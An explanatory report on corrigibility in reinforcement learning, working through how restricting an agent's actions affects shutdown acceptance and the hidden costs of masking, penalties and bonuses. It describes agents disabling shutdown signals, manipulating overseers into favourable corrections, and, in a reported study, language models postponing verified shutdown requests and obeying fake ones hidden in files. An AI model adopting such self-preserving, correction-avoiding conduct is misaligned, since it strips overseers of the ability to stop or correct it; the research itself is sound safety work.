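# What It Costs to Restrict an Agent's Actions So That It Accepts Correction

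## Agents, goals and accepting correction

A corrigible agent has no incentive to stop the people in charge of it from shutting it down or changing its goal. AI safety researchers would like artificial agents to have this property. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the term in *Corrigibility* (2015) and argued that most agents would lack the property unless someone designed it in.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives three main reasons for changing an agent's goal. Designers may have specified the wrong goal, as when training on user approval produced chatbots that flattered their users. They may have specified the right goal, but the agent learned a different one. Or people may have changed their minds about what they want. In each case, the correction works only if the agent allows it.

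One way to make sure an agent accepts correction is to limit what it can do, for instance by removing any action that refuses a correction. Such a limit can make the agent worse at its task. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, offers a way to calculate how much worse.

### Rewards and action-values

At each time step the agent is in a *state*, which describes everything relevant about its situation. It chooses an *action* from the *action space*, the set of actions available in that state. It then receives a *reward*, which is a number, and moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, this setup is a Markov decision process.

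Most agents must weigh reward now against reward later. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), does this. It is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by it once. The value V of a state under a given policy, in the standard definition that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, is the expected sum of all future rewards, discounted in this way. The *action-value* Q is the same sum for an agent that first takes a particular action and follows the policy afterwards:

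Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, R is the reward, and E is the average over random outcomes.

For example, a robot might stand on the first tile of a five-tile corridor and receive a reward of 10 for stepping onto the fifth. The first three moves earn nothing and the fourth earns 10, so at γ = 0.9, moving forward now has an action-value of 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. Applying the equation one tile at a time gives the same answer, since a step forward is worth 10 from the fourth tile, 9 from the third, 8.1 from the second and 7.29 from the first. Standing still for one step and then walking is worth 6.561, so a robot that picks the highest action-value walks. With γ = 0 the robot is *myopic*, meaning that only the reward for the present action counts, so walking and standing still are both worth 0 from the first tile.

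*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) offers another interpretation of the discount factor, in which there is a 1 − γ chance at each step of permanently entering a "death" state that gives no reward. At γ = 0.9, the robot survives three steps with probability 0.729, and 0.729 × 10 is again 7.29. Shutdown is a similar state, except that people cause it and the robot may be able to change its probability.

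### Why agents keep their goals

Suppose the robot's overseers ask it to shut down on half of its walks along the corridor. If it always accepts, it reaches the target on only the other half, and a walk is worth 3.645 on average. If it can ignore the request without penalty, a walk is still worth 7.29. The robot gets no reward for staying switched on, so the whole difference comes from reaching the target more often.

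In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. He summarized the argument on a slide in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell Workshop* (2017) as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot's tendency to preserve itself follows from the directive, and is neither innate nor added by an engineer.

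Thornley (2024) proved in *The shutdown problem* that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something they value to do so. The abstract of another version of the paper adds that more patient agents will sacrifice more. In the corridor, for example, suppose the robot can avoid shutdown only by taking a detour that switches the signal off. Each extra step multiplies the value of the walk by γ, so the detour is worthwhile as long as more than half the value remains. At γ = 0.9 the robot will take up to six extra steps, and at γ = 0.99, where it is more patient, it will take up to 68.

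The same reasoning covers a change of goal. An agent that maximises some score U judges every possible future by U, including futures in which its programmers have given it a different score to maximise. Those futures usually rate poorly because nobody in them is working on U any more. Soares and colleagues stress that this holds even if the agent realises that its programmers meant to give it the other goal all along, because knowing what they intended does not change the agent's goal.

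In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) simulated an agent that runs a car factory and can build ten cars per time step, petrol or electric. A petrol car earns the agent 2 until the public presses a button against petrol cars, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1, so a step of production is worth 20 before the button press and 10 after it. The agent can also build one fewer petrol car in a step, losing 2, and use that capacity to lobby for a later press. Without lobbying, the public presses the button at the end of the sixth step. In the simulations, an agent with any lobbying power used it to delay the press, but switched to electric cars as instructed once the press came.

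An agent can escape a correction in two ways. It can *refuse* the correction, by carrying on after the request arrives, or *avoid* it, by acting so that the request never arrives. The factory agent never refused a correction, but it still worked against the people who might correct it.

Hudson treats shutdown and a change of goal as versions of the same thing. Shutdown changes the agent's goal to one that requires no further action, while changing the goal is like shutting down one agent and replacing it with another. Here, *update* means either one. They differ in practice. Soares and colleagues call shutdown "a brute form of correction", and it is harder to define than it sounds, because an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it immediately dropped the controls of its heavy machinery. But judged by the old goal, both cause the same kind of loss,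 since the agent that was pursuing that goal is gone.

The short reference entry *no coffee if dead* limits Russell's remark to cases where no one has taken measures to prevent the result and the agent is aware enough to connect its being off with the coffee not arriving. A myopic agent is another exception. With γ = 0, the corridor robot loses nothing by shutdown, though it also has no reason to walk to the target.

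*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) raises a more serious objection. An agent may not seek survival even if survival would help it achieve some goal, because it may have other goals, such as respect for human preferences, that conflict with seeking survival. To predict what it will do, one would need to know all its goals and how it weighs them. This is a good objection to forecasts of catastrophe, which are Thorstad's target, but it is less reassuring to a designer who has to choose a reward function. In the corridor, the incentive follows arithmetically from the reward function and remains until the designer adds something to outweigh it.

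### The demands of 2015

Soares and colleagues set out what they wanted from an agent with a shutdown button. They framed their demands as conditions on its utility function, the score that the agent maximises:

1. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It must give no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It must give no incentive to cause the press.
4. It must favour building new agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
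5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise the score for its normal task.

Nayebi (2026) still uses a paraphrase of this list as the definition of corrigibility.

The requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown is there because the simplest way to stop an agent from resisting shutdown is to reward it for shutting down, and that reward is easy to get wrong. If the corridor robot receives 20 for accepting a shutdown request, it does better to wait where the requests come than to walk on to a target worth 10. Soares and colleagues feared something worse, that an agent would deliberately do harm so that its programmers would shut it down. Thorstad leaves this requirement out because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. That seems right for the catastrophic case, but it does not help with a robot that waits for a shutdown request to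 get the reward.

Without the requirement about new agents, an agent that obeys its own button could still write a successor, or the control software for a fleet of machines, that has no button.

The last demand makes lost performance part of the problem. An agent whose only available action is to stand still never resists or provokes shutdown, and it builds nothing. It satisfies the other four demands but is useless. Thornley's version of the problem includes a milder form of the last demand, that the agent "otherwise pursue goals competently". Thorstad uses the term "safety tax" for the performance lost by making a model accept shutdown. A proposal for corrigible agents therefore needs to measure both how reliably the agent accepts updates and how much worse it does its job.

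The 2015 list sets no limit on how much task performance an agent may give up to remain correctable. Soares and colleagues noticed a tension between keeping new agents obedient and maximising the task score, because checking that every new subsystem responds to the shutdown button takes time and effort. They pointed out that an agent required to ensure this regardless of the effort would pour resources into verifying and reverifying that it could still shut down. They left open how much effort the agent should devote to these checks.

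### Designated channels

A corrigible agent should not obey just anyone. If a stranger could halt a delivery robot by shouting at it, or rewrite its goal with a line of text on a web page, accepting updates would be a weakness. Hudson therefore asks the agent to accept updates that arrive through *designated channels*, which are routes the overseers are entitled to use, such as a shutdown button or a digitally signed message. The agent may resist interference through any other route, and often should. Someone still has to decide which channels count and who may use them, and Hudson warns that a corrigible agent could just as easily be given a goal that serves narrow private interests.

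Tests on current language models show how much the channel for a shutdown request matters. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a shutdown request partway through recorded sessions of AI agents doing programming and command-line tasks, then recorded what seven models did next. The models could ask to have the request's cryptographic signature checked. Over 63,000 trials, they failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on sessions from real developers.

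Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tasks without the signature check, so that the request was plain text of unknown origin. On the command-line tasks, the non-compliance rate of the worst performer, Qwen 3.8 27B, rose from 11.7% to 47.5%. Ignoring unverified requests is partly a strength, because some may be fake. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read during their work, Qwen stopped for none of 32, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had obeyed genuine requests far more often, stopped for 26. Models that obey their operators tend to obey impostors too when they cannot tell the two apart.

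In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the refusals and postponements came after the signature check had confirmed to the model that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 verified one request and then put off the shutdown, saying that its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". This doesn't establish that the model was calculating discounted reward, since the explanation is its own. The benchmark trials also executed none of the commands that the models issued, so they measure how models respond, not whether they succeed in resisting. Still, the remark resembles Russell's coffee argument, and it shows that an agent can recognise a designated channel without accepting the instructions that come through it.

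Corrigibility is a property of goals and the incentives they create. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines a related but distinct property of learning, *safe interruptibility*. Supervisors may repeatedly override a safely interruptible agent while it learns, and in the limit it still acts as if no one would override it again.

### Limits in place of incentives

If an agent has a reason to refuse updates, a designer can try to remove either the reason or the agent's ability to refuse. Removing the ability works well for simple machines. Holtman gives the example of a self-driving car with a physical emergency switch, which is safe enough as long as the car controls nothing that can damage the switch or keep people away from it. This approach is harder with agents that can find or build new ways to act on the world.

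Soares and colleagues advised against relying on restraint for such agents. They thought it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because an agent more intelligent than its designers might find a way around limits they thought were secure. The corridor example suggests that restraint could be a problem even without superior intelligence. Removing the robot's option to ignore a shutdown request doesn't change its reward function. An uninterrupted walk is still worth 7.29 and an interruptible one 3.645, so the robot will learn to avoid interruption as far as its remaining actions allow. What does an agent lose, and what does it learn, when its designers limit its actions so that it must accept correction?

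## Ways to limit an agent's actions and the costs that follow

Suppose a delivery robot's shortest route crosses a school playground that it must stay out of. Its designers can remove the playground from its list of moves before it chooses. They can have other software steer it onto the road whenever it picks the playground. Or they can leave the playground open and deduct reward each time the robot crosses it. The robot may end up on the road in all three cases, but it will have learned different things about the playground, and it may behave differently if someone later lifts the restriction.

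### Masking, replacement and their relatives

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 papers on learning agents that are guaranteed never to take unsafe actions, during or after training. It sorts the methods by how they handle a forbidden action.

*Action masking* removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. *Action replacement* lets the agent choose, then replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one. The substitute can be a random permitted action or a fixed fallback, such as braking. *Action projection* carries out the permitted action nearest to the one the agent chose. If a robot limited to 1 metre per second chooses 1.4, projection sets its speed to 1, whereas replacement might set it to 0.3 or stop the robot. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which is easy to find for speeds and steering angles but may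 not exist for a list of unrelated moves.

These methods all use a test to determine which actions the agent may take. Krasowski and colleagues require that the test never pass an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one.

An *interruption* occurs when a supervisor temporarily overrides the agent, so that the machine carries out the supervisor's actions instead of the agent's. It may last one step or many, and it need not depend on what the agent was about to do. A warehouse operator who takes over a robot's controls for a minute is interrupting it even if the robot was doing nothing forbidden. The moment the agent regains control is the *handback*.

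A penalty leaves every action available and subtracts reward for some of them, so the agent weighs the penalty against what the action would gain. The corridor robot would lose 7.29 by shutting down on its first tile, so a penalty of 5 for refusing a shutdown request won't change its choice, but a penalty of 8 will. The same penalty fails on the fourth tile, where the next step is worth 10. A mask on refusal works on both tiles. Krasowski and colleagues note that agents trained with penalties alone can behave unsafely while they are still learning, and that a handwritten penalty may leave out details that the agent then exploits.

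### Actions that can only accept updates

To apply these methods to corrections, one has to treat accepting a correction as something the agent chooses. Hudson does this by splitting every action into two parts. One is a *base action*, such as moving forward. The other is a single bit, which is 1 if the agent accepts any update that arrives during the action and 0 if it refuses. In symbols, the action space is

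A = A_base × {0, 1}

A robot that can move forward, move back, wait or press a button has four base actions. It can take each one while accepting updates or while refusing them, so it has eight actions. If the designers fix the bit at 1, the robot has only the four actions that accept updates.

Fixing the bit this way is a form of masking. The designers could get the same behaviour by replacement, letting the robot choose "forward, refuse" but carrying out "forward, accept" instead. Either way, something outside the agent, such as a power switch that its software cannot override, has to enforce the restriction.

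The restriction leaves every base action in place, including any that stop a request from arriving. In Hudson's example, a robot on a grid of tiles can press a button that disables shutdown signals, and a ban on refusals gives it a reason to do so. The designers could also remove the button press, but Hudson objects that this doesn't generalise, because there may be too many ways of blocking a signal to list, and the agent may notice some that its designers missed.

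### What a masked agent learns about the missing action

Consider an agent that has just received a shutdown request and has three possible responses. It ignores the request with probability 0.5, shuts down at once with probability 0.3, and finishes its current step before shutting down with probability 0.2. The designers mask the first response. The other two add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives the new probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4. Krasowski and colleagues write the general rule as

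π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b π(b | s)

where π is the original policy, π_m is the masked one, φ is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, and the sum runs over the permitted actions b. The two surviving responses keep their ratio of three to two.

The agent will now never ignore the request, but it hasn't learned that ignoring requests is a bad idea. Many learning algorithms store a score z for each action and choose an action with probability proportional to e^z. After each trial they adjust the scores along the *gradient*, which measures how much a small change in each score would improve the results. Under the mask, the probabilities are

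π_m(a | s) = e^(z_a) / Σ_b e^(z_b)

and the score of the missing action appears nowhere in this formula. Its gradient is therefore zero and training leaves it alone. If the designers lift the mask straight away, the agent again ignores half of all requests.

Suppose instead that the agent trains under the mask until it shuts down at once with probability 0.9 and finishes its step first with probability 0.1. In the simplest case, with a separate score for each action and plain gradient steps, the agent will now ignore a request with probability 0.38 when the mask is lifted. That is lower than 0.5 only because the score for shutting down at once has grown. The agent has not tried ignoring a request, so it has no new evidence about what would happen if it did. In a neural network, where all actions share the same internal weights, training on the permitted actions can also raise or lower the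 score for ignoring a request, again without any evidence about that action.

Algorithms that learn action-values behave similarly, but the mask also changes what they learn about the steps that lead up to a request. They estimate the value of an action partly from the best action available in the next state, and Krasowski and colleagues explain that, under a mask, they consider only the permitted actions when choosing that best one. The stored value of refusing a request therefore does not change, but the value of walking into a place where requests arrive goes down, because the agent can no longer refuse there.

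### Which action gets the credit

Replacement raises a problem that masking avoids, because the agent proposes one action and the machine carries out another. Suppose the corridor robot receives a shutdown request on its first tile and proposes to refuse. It expects 7.29 from refusing, but the designers' software shuts it down and it gets 0. The training algorithm then has to record the 0 against either the refusal or the shutdown.

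If the robot records the result under the action it proposed, its estimate for refusing falls from 7.29 towards 0. Accepting is also worth 0, so the robot becomes indifferent between the two. If it records the result under the action carried out, it correctly learns that accepting is worth 0, but its estimate for refusing stays at 7.29, so it keeps proposing to refuse. Designers can also subtract a penalty from the result recorded under the proposed action. With a penalty of 1, refusing is worth −1 and the robot comes to prefer accepting. Krasowski and colleagues list a further option that combines the penalty with a record of the action carried out.

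These choices matter most if the replacement software fails or someone switches it off. The robot that still values refusal at 7.29 refuses the next request. The indifferent robot may accept or refuse, and after one successful refusal it has a reason to refuse again. The penalised robot keeps accepting as long as it never tries refusing.

The right choice also depends on the learning algorithm. An *on-policy* algorithm learns the value of the behaviour the agent is currently following, so it assumes that the agent chose the actions in its training data. This assumption fails when other software chose them. An *off-policy* algorithm can learn about one policy from data that another produced, so it should work better with such data.

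### The best possible score and the score an agent reaches

Taking options away cannot raise the best score that an agent could achieve. Let A(s) be the full set of actions in each state s, and B(s) the permitted ones, so that every action in B(s) is also in A(s). The proof takes two lines:

1. Every policy that chooses only from B is also a policy that chooses from A.
2. The best policy over A is therefore at least as good as the best policy over B, or max V(s) over B ≤ max V(s) over A.

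Removing actions does not lower the best reward an agent can achieve if some best policy never uses those actions. For example, a robot loses nothing when its designers stop it from crossing a playground if that route was already longer than another. This assumes that the environment and the rewards stay the same, and that the agent finds the best policy both with and without the restriction.

A restriction can help real agents, which often don't find the best policy. The robot with four base actions and a free accept-or-refuse bit has eight choices at each step, or 4,096 possible sequences over a four-step walk. Fixing the bit reduces that to 256. Learning algorithms don't try every sequence, but a smaller set leaves fewer bad ones to explore.

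In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, restricted agents earned more reward than unrestricted ones at the start of training and reached a final policy about as fast or faster. The researchers attribute this partly to the smaller action space, but note that an unrestricted agent sometimes learns more about its environment by trying forbidden actions. When a mask permits only one or two actions, the agent has too few to compare and cannot learn properly.

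### A benchmark from 2022

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated control tasks: balancing a pendulum upright, and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. All three methods permitted only actions that kept the machine within the same set of states, from which it could always stay safe according to a prior calculation.

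The researchers trained agents with four learning algorithms, one of them in two versions, and ran each of the five set-ups with ten random seeds. Each run on the drone task lasted 200,000 steps. The replacement software substituted a random permitted action, and training credited the action the agent had proposed. The researchers then tested the agents over 30 episodes. PPO is an on-policy algorithm and TD3 an off-policy one. For three of the set-ups, the average rewards on the drone task were as follows, where closer to zero is better.

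| Learning algorithm | Unrestricted | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3, continuous actions | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

The unrestricted agents in the first and third rows never learned the task. Their safety violation rates in the test were 0.94 and 0.95, while the restricted agents had no violations, and every restriction greatly improved the reward. In the middle row, the unrestricted agent learned to hover and had no violations in the test, and each restriction lowered the average reward. The drop under replacement was tiny compared with the standard deviation of the results, which was 0.16. The drops under projection and masking were larger, though the results for those methods varied almost as much.

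Replacement did best on average across all five set-ups. The pendulum task was too easy to show differences between the methods, and most agents, restricted or not, finished close to −0.07.

Making an agent accept updates is unlikely to produce gains this large. The drone's task was to hover at a fixed point, and the restriction helped because the permitted actions kept it in a safe region around that point. Accepting a shutdown request brings the corridor robot no closer to its target. The masking results also don't apply well to accepting updates. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues had to invent a form of masking that shrinks the agent's range of actions to a smaller box with the same centre, which excludes some permitted actions whenever the permitted set has another shape. An accept-or-refuse bit has only two values, so masking one of them is trivial.

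The results on credit are more relevant to corrigibility. For PPO with replacement, the researchers measured how often the software still altered the agents' actions after training. When training had credited the action carried out, the software altered 86% of actions in the continuous version and 82% in the discrete one, so these agents had barely learned to stop proposing forbidden actions. When training credited the proposed action, the figures were 23% and 2%, and adding a penalty reduced them to 10% and 0%. For TD3 the choice made little difference. The software altered between 7% and 13% of actions under all three rules, and crediting the action carried out gave the lowest figure.

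Projection moves a forbidden action only to the edge of the permitted set, which often leaves the agent with even fewer permitted actions at the next step. After several forbidden proposals in a row, almost none may be left. Small numerical errors can also make the nearest permitted action impossible to compute. The researchers advised against projection unless the designer already has the necessary equations, and they favoured replacement with a penalty.

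### Five costs

The benchmark scored each method by the reward its agents collected. For an agent that has to accept correction, this single number combines losses that have different causes and remedies. The literature has no agreed list of these losses, and the five categories used here are only a convenience.

Reward lost under the old goal after a wanted update should not count as a cost. When Holtman's factory agent switches to electric cars after the button press, it earns half as much reward per step under its old goal. But the public no longer wants petrol cars, and the button was meant to stop their production. If this loss counted as a cost, every successful correction would look like a failure. Hudson's main theorem on performance similarly compares reward under the original goal only up to the point where a designated channel carries an update signal.

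An unwanted update, however, causes a real loss of reward. If someone presses the shutdown button by accident, the robot fails to reach its target even though the overseers still want it to. This is the most obvious kind of loss, *reward lost with the removed options*. It is the gap in the subset inequality, and extra training will not close it. The loss also grows when the test for permitted actions is too cautious. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose safety test is so strict that the car stands at the side of the road forever.

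Some developers accept this cost openly. In September 2026, Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for its own models (*Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). The draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026). It also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a restriction, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). For example, a model would have to leave a job unfinished if it could finish only by using a password that nobody gave it permission to use. The cost depends on how often the rules block work that people legitimately want done.

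Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). A written rule does not by itself stop a model from taking an action. Microsoft would still have to train its models to follow the code or build software around them to enforce it, and its choice would affect the remaining costs.

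An agent that cannot refuse updates may try to avoid receiving them, and the result is *reward spent on avoidance*. If the corridor robot takes two extra steps to switch off the shutdown signal, the value of its walk falls from 7.29 to 5.90. When nobody was going to ask it to stop, the robot loses 1.39 without gaining anything. This loss differs from that of a removed option because the direct route is still available and the robot chooses not to take it.

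*Slower or worse learning* is the gap between the best policy the restriction allows and the one the agent finds. More training or a better algorithm can reduce it. The PPO agents that kept proposing forbidden actions had this gap, and changing how training assigned credit closed most of it. A restriction can also shrink the gap, as it did in the drone set-ups where the unrestricted agents never learned the task.

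An agent may also show *worse performance after handback*. If a warehouse operator steers a robot out of the way and leaves it in an aisle it has never visited, the robot has to continue from a position its training may not have covered. The loss appears only after the operator returns control, so a test that ends with the interruption will miss it.

*Corrections that never arrive* are the hardest cost to see, because they raise the agent's own reward. Suppose again that the overseers want to stop the corridor robot on half of its walks. A robot that goes straight ahead and accepts every request earns an average of 3.645 per walk, while one that takes the two-step detour earns 5.90 because it always reaches the target. Neither robot refuses a request, so a designer who compared only refusals and average reward would pick the robot that takes the detour, even though nobody can stop it. To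 find the problem, the designer would have to count the requests the overseers tried to send and check how many reached the robot.

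## Why an agent that cannot refuse updates tries not to receive them

The claim that a ban on refusing updates leads an agent to avoid them rests on four premises:

1. The agent cares about future reward, as measured by its present goal.
2. It can foresee that an update would end its pursuit of that goal.
3. It has some action that makes the update less likely.
4. That action costs less reward than the update would.

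An agent that meets all four conditions and cannot refuse updates does best by avoiding them.

### A longer corridor

Hudson tested agents on a grid where reaching the target earned a reward of 32, γ was 0.95, and tiles on the way had a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown. Consider the same numbers in a simple corridor with one such tile, where the distances are invented. If the robot walks straight ahead, it crosses the tile after 5 steps and collects its reward after 10, but it earns nothing more if it shuts down. A button that disables the shutdown signal lies 3 steps behind the starting point, so pressing it adds 6 steps to the walk.

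| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight and refuse any request | 32 × 0.95¹⁰ | 19.16 |
| Press the button first | 32 × 0.95¹⁶ | 14.08 |
| Walk straight and accept any request | 0.1 × 32 × 0.95¹⁰ | 1.92 |

The last plan pays only on the 10% of walks when no signal comes.

While the robot can refuse requests, it has no reason to press the button. Pressing it would reduce the value of the walk by 5.08 and protect the robot only from a request it can ignore without losing anything. Once the designers ban refusal, pressing the button is worth 14.08 and not pressing it is worth 1.92, so the robot presses it. The ban reduces the value of the walk by 26.5%, yet the overseers still cannot stop the robot and can no longer see it ignore them.

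A much longer detour would also pay. If q is the probability of a shutdown on the direct route and d is the number of extra steps, the robot prefers the detour whenever

γ^d > 1 − q

With γ = 0.95 and q = 0.9, this holds for detours of up to 44 steps. With a 44-step detour, the robot walks 54 steps instead of 10 and gives up almost 90% of the walk's value to protect the rest. If the signal came on only 10% of walks, the robot would accept at most 2 extra steps. Agents that expect frequent correction therefore go furthest to avoid it, and overseers are likely to correct an agent most often when something is wrong with its goal.

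Thornley's theorems on shutdown buttons lead to a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent maximises a reward. In Thornley's model, pressing the button shuts the agent down immediately, so the agent cannot refuse. Whether it tries to prevent a press or cause one depends on which outcome it prefers, and a second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference.

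### Penalties and bonuses

Designers could penalize refusal instead of banning it. Once the penalty exceeds about 7.3, walking straight and refusing is worth less than the detour, so the robot goes to the button and disables the signal. Raising the penalty further changes nothing, because a robot that has disabled the signal has nothing to refuse and never incurs the penalty.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the governance of AI agents, cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards cannot express the rule that an agent must never disobey a shutdown command. The penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any task reward, so the designer has to rank obedience above every other objective. Even with that ranking, the corridor robot can still press the button, because pressing it doesn't disobey a command.

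A bonus for accepting shutdown reduces the value an agent loses by accepting an update. Hudson tried bonuses of 2 and 128. The corridor robot would collect its bonus after 5 steps on 90% of walks, so a bonus of b adds 0.9 × 0.95⁵ × b, or about 0.70b, to the value of accepting.

| Bonus | Straight, refuse | Button first | Straight, accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.16 | 14.08 | 3.31 |
| 25 | 19.16 | 14.08 | 19.33 |
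| 128 | 19.16 | 14.08 | 91.06 |

With a bonus of 2, the robot still refuses if it can and presses the button if it can't. It prefers accepting to refusing only when the bonus reaches about 24.8, which is the value of the rest of the walk to a robot standing on the signal tile. If the designers also ban refusal, a bonus of about 17.5 is enough, because accepting only has to be better than the detour.

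A bonus can also be too large. No signal comes on one walk in ten, and the robot can then try again by stepping off the tile and back on, which takes two steps and is worthwhile once the bonus exceeds about 27.7. With a bonus of 128, retrying until a signal comes is worth 114 to a robot on the tile, compared with 24.8 for finishing the walk.

A bonus without a ban therefore works only between 24.8 and 27.7, and this range depends on the task. If the target were 20 steps away instead of 10, the range would be 14.8 to 16.6. A bonus of 25, which works for the shorter walk, would then make the robot wait around the signal tile for someone to shut it down.

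Soares and colleagues proved a general version of this result. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. After a press it shuts down, because it gets a fixed payoff for doing so. The agent will pay to prevent the press if that payoff is lower than

v − (p/δ)χ

Here v is the value of the preventive action if no press follows, and χ is how much the agent loses by taking that action instead of behaving normally. The chance of no press under normal behaviour is p, and the preventive action raises it by δ. In the corridor this gives 14.08 − (0.1/0.9) × 5.08 = 13.52. The robot receives its bonus after 5 steps, so the bonus itself has to be 13.52/0.95⁵, which is again about 17.5.

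The second theorem covers payoffs that are too high, where the agent accepts a loss to cause a press. In the small model, a payoff that exactly matches what the agent could earn without a press removes the incentives to cause or prevent one. Someone would have to work out that payoff for every situation the agent might face.

Some researchers think an agent that seeks shutdown would be an improvement. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argues that such an agent would push its own off button if it had access to it, whereas other agents might gather resources and guard against being turned off. A shutdown-seeking agent could also serve as a tripwire. While it is too weak to reach its off switch, it does useful work as a secondary objective, and if it becomes capable enough to escape control, it shuts itself down. *The Law of Stop* compares this to a pressure valve. A tripwire could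 be valuable for dangerous systems, but overseers would still lack a delivery robot that stops when they ask and otherwise makes deliveries.

### Banning the button as well

If the designers ban both refusing the update and using the button, they solve the problem in this corridor. The robot walks straight ahead and accepts the update, because 1.92 is now the best it can get.

The problem returns if the corridor offers slightly more options. Suppose a side passage avoids the signal tile but adds 20 steps. Taking it is worth 6.87, so the robot takes it. The designers can close the passage, but the robot may need it when something blocks the main route. Or suppose the robot can outlast the operator's shift by waiting 40 steps before it sets off. Waiting is worth 2.46, which is still more than 1.92. The designers can ban waiting, but then the robot cannot stop to let someone pass. A list of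 bans is hard to complete, and it may take away actions that the robot needs for its work.

Soares and colleagues expected penalties to have the same problem. An agent penalized for deceiving its programmers still gains if they believe something false, so it has a reason to look for ways of influencing them that fall outside the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues compared adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

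### Corrections that leave the agent something to gain

Shutdown takes away everything the corridor robot was going to earn. Other updates may take away less. TurnTrout, in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, analysed a small example of this. (TurnTrout is the online name of the researcher Alex Turner, and VNM refers to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice.)

An agent plans over ten time steps and can end up in one of three places, A, B or C. Its reward depends only on where it is at the last step. At the first step, people correct it, and it must then follow a new policy that leads to A unless it chooses an action called "disable", which leaves it free to go to any of the three places.

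Suppose A is worth 3, B is worth 5 and C is worth 8. If the agent accepts the correction, its new policy leads to A and it gets 3. If it disables the correction, it can reach C and get 8, so it gains 5 by disabling. If the new policy also led to C, the agent would get 8 either way and have no reason to disable the correction. The agent's gain from avoiding a correction is the most it could get without the correction minus what it would get after being corrected.

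TurnTrout then asked how often an agent would be willing to accept a correction. If the three rewards are all different, A has the highest in a third of the ways to assign them to the places. With n places, the fraction is 1/n, so the more options the agent has, the less likely a correction is to lead where it already wanted to go. These fractions treat every assignment as equally likely, but designers do not pick reward functions at random.

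The corridor robot behaves in the same way. If the update gives it a new errand that happens to take it to its old target 10 steps late, walking straight and accepting the update is worth 12.24 instead of 1.92. The longest detour worth taking falls from 44 steps to 8, so the 6-step detour to the button is still worth taking.

So far the correction has been fixed in advance. If people instead choose it based on what they observe, the agent may be able to steer them towards a correction it likes, such as one that leads to C. A wider choice of corrections therefore gives the agent less reason to avoid correction altogether, but more reason to manipulate the people who choose. Rewarding the agent for ending up corrected doesn't solve this. TurnTrout found that a large enough reward makes the agent accept every correction but, like the bonus of 128, also makes it manipulate people into correcting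 it when they otherwise wouldn't.

A commenter on the post objected that the proof covers only rewards that depend on where the agent ends up. A reward that depends on the whole path can penalise the act of disabling. TurnTrout had already called such a penalty a "hacky prohibition", and it requires the designer to recognise every act that amounts to disabling.

### Agents that look only a short way ahead

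A fully myopic robot would not avoid updates, but it would not set off down the corridor either. A compromise is to give the robot a *horizon*, so that it counts only rewards that arrive within a certain number of steps.

With a horizon of 10 to 15 steps, the robot sees the reward at the end of the direct walk but not the one at the end of the 16-step detour. If it cannot refuse updates, it walks straight ahead and accepts the update. With a shorter horizon it sees no reward and has no reason to set off, and with a longer one it presses the button. *MONA* (2025), a paper on training agents with short horizons, describes adjusting the horizon as a way to trade safety against performance. Perfect optimisation over the full horizon always earns more reward than optimisation over a shorter one.

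The right setting depends on details the designers may not know. If the button were 2 steps behind the start instead of 3, a robot with a horizon of 14 would find it.

*MONA* stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The agent optimizes only its immediate reward, but that reward is a person's judgement of how good the action will be in the long run, so the agent can use the person's foresight without planning ahead itself. The person can give a low score to any step towards the button, but might not if they don't understand what it does.

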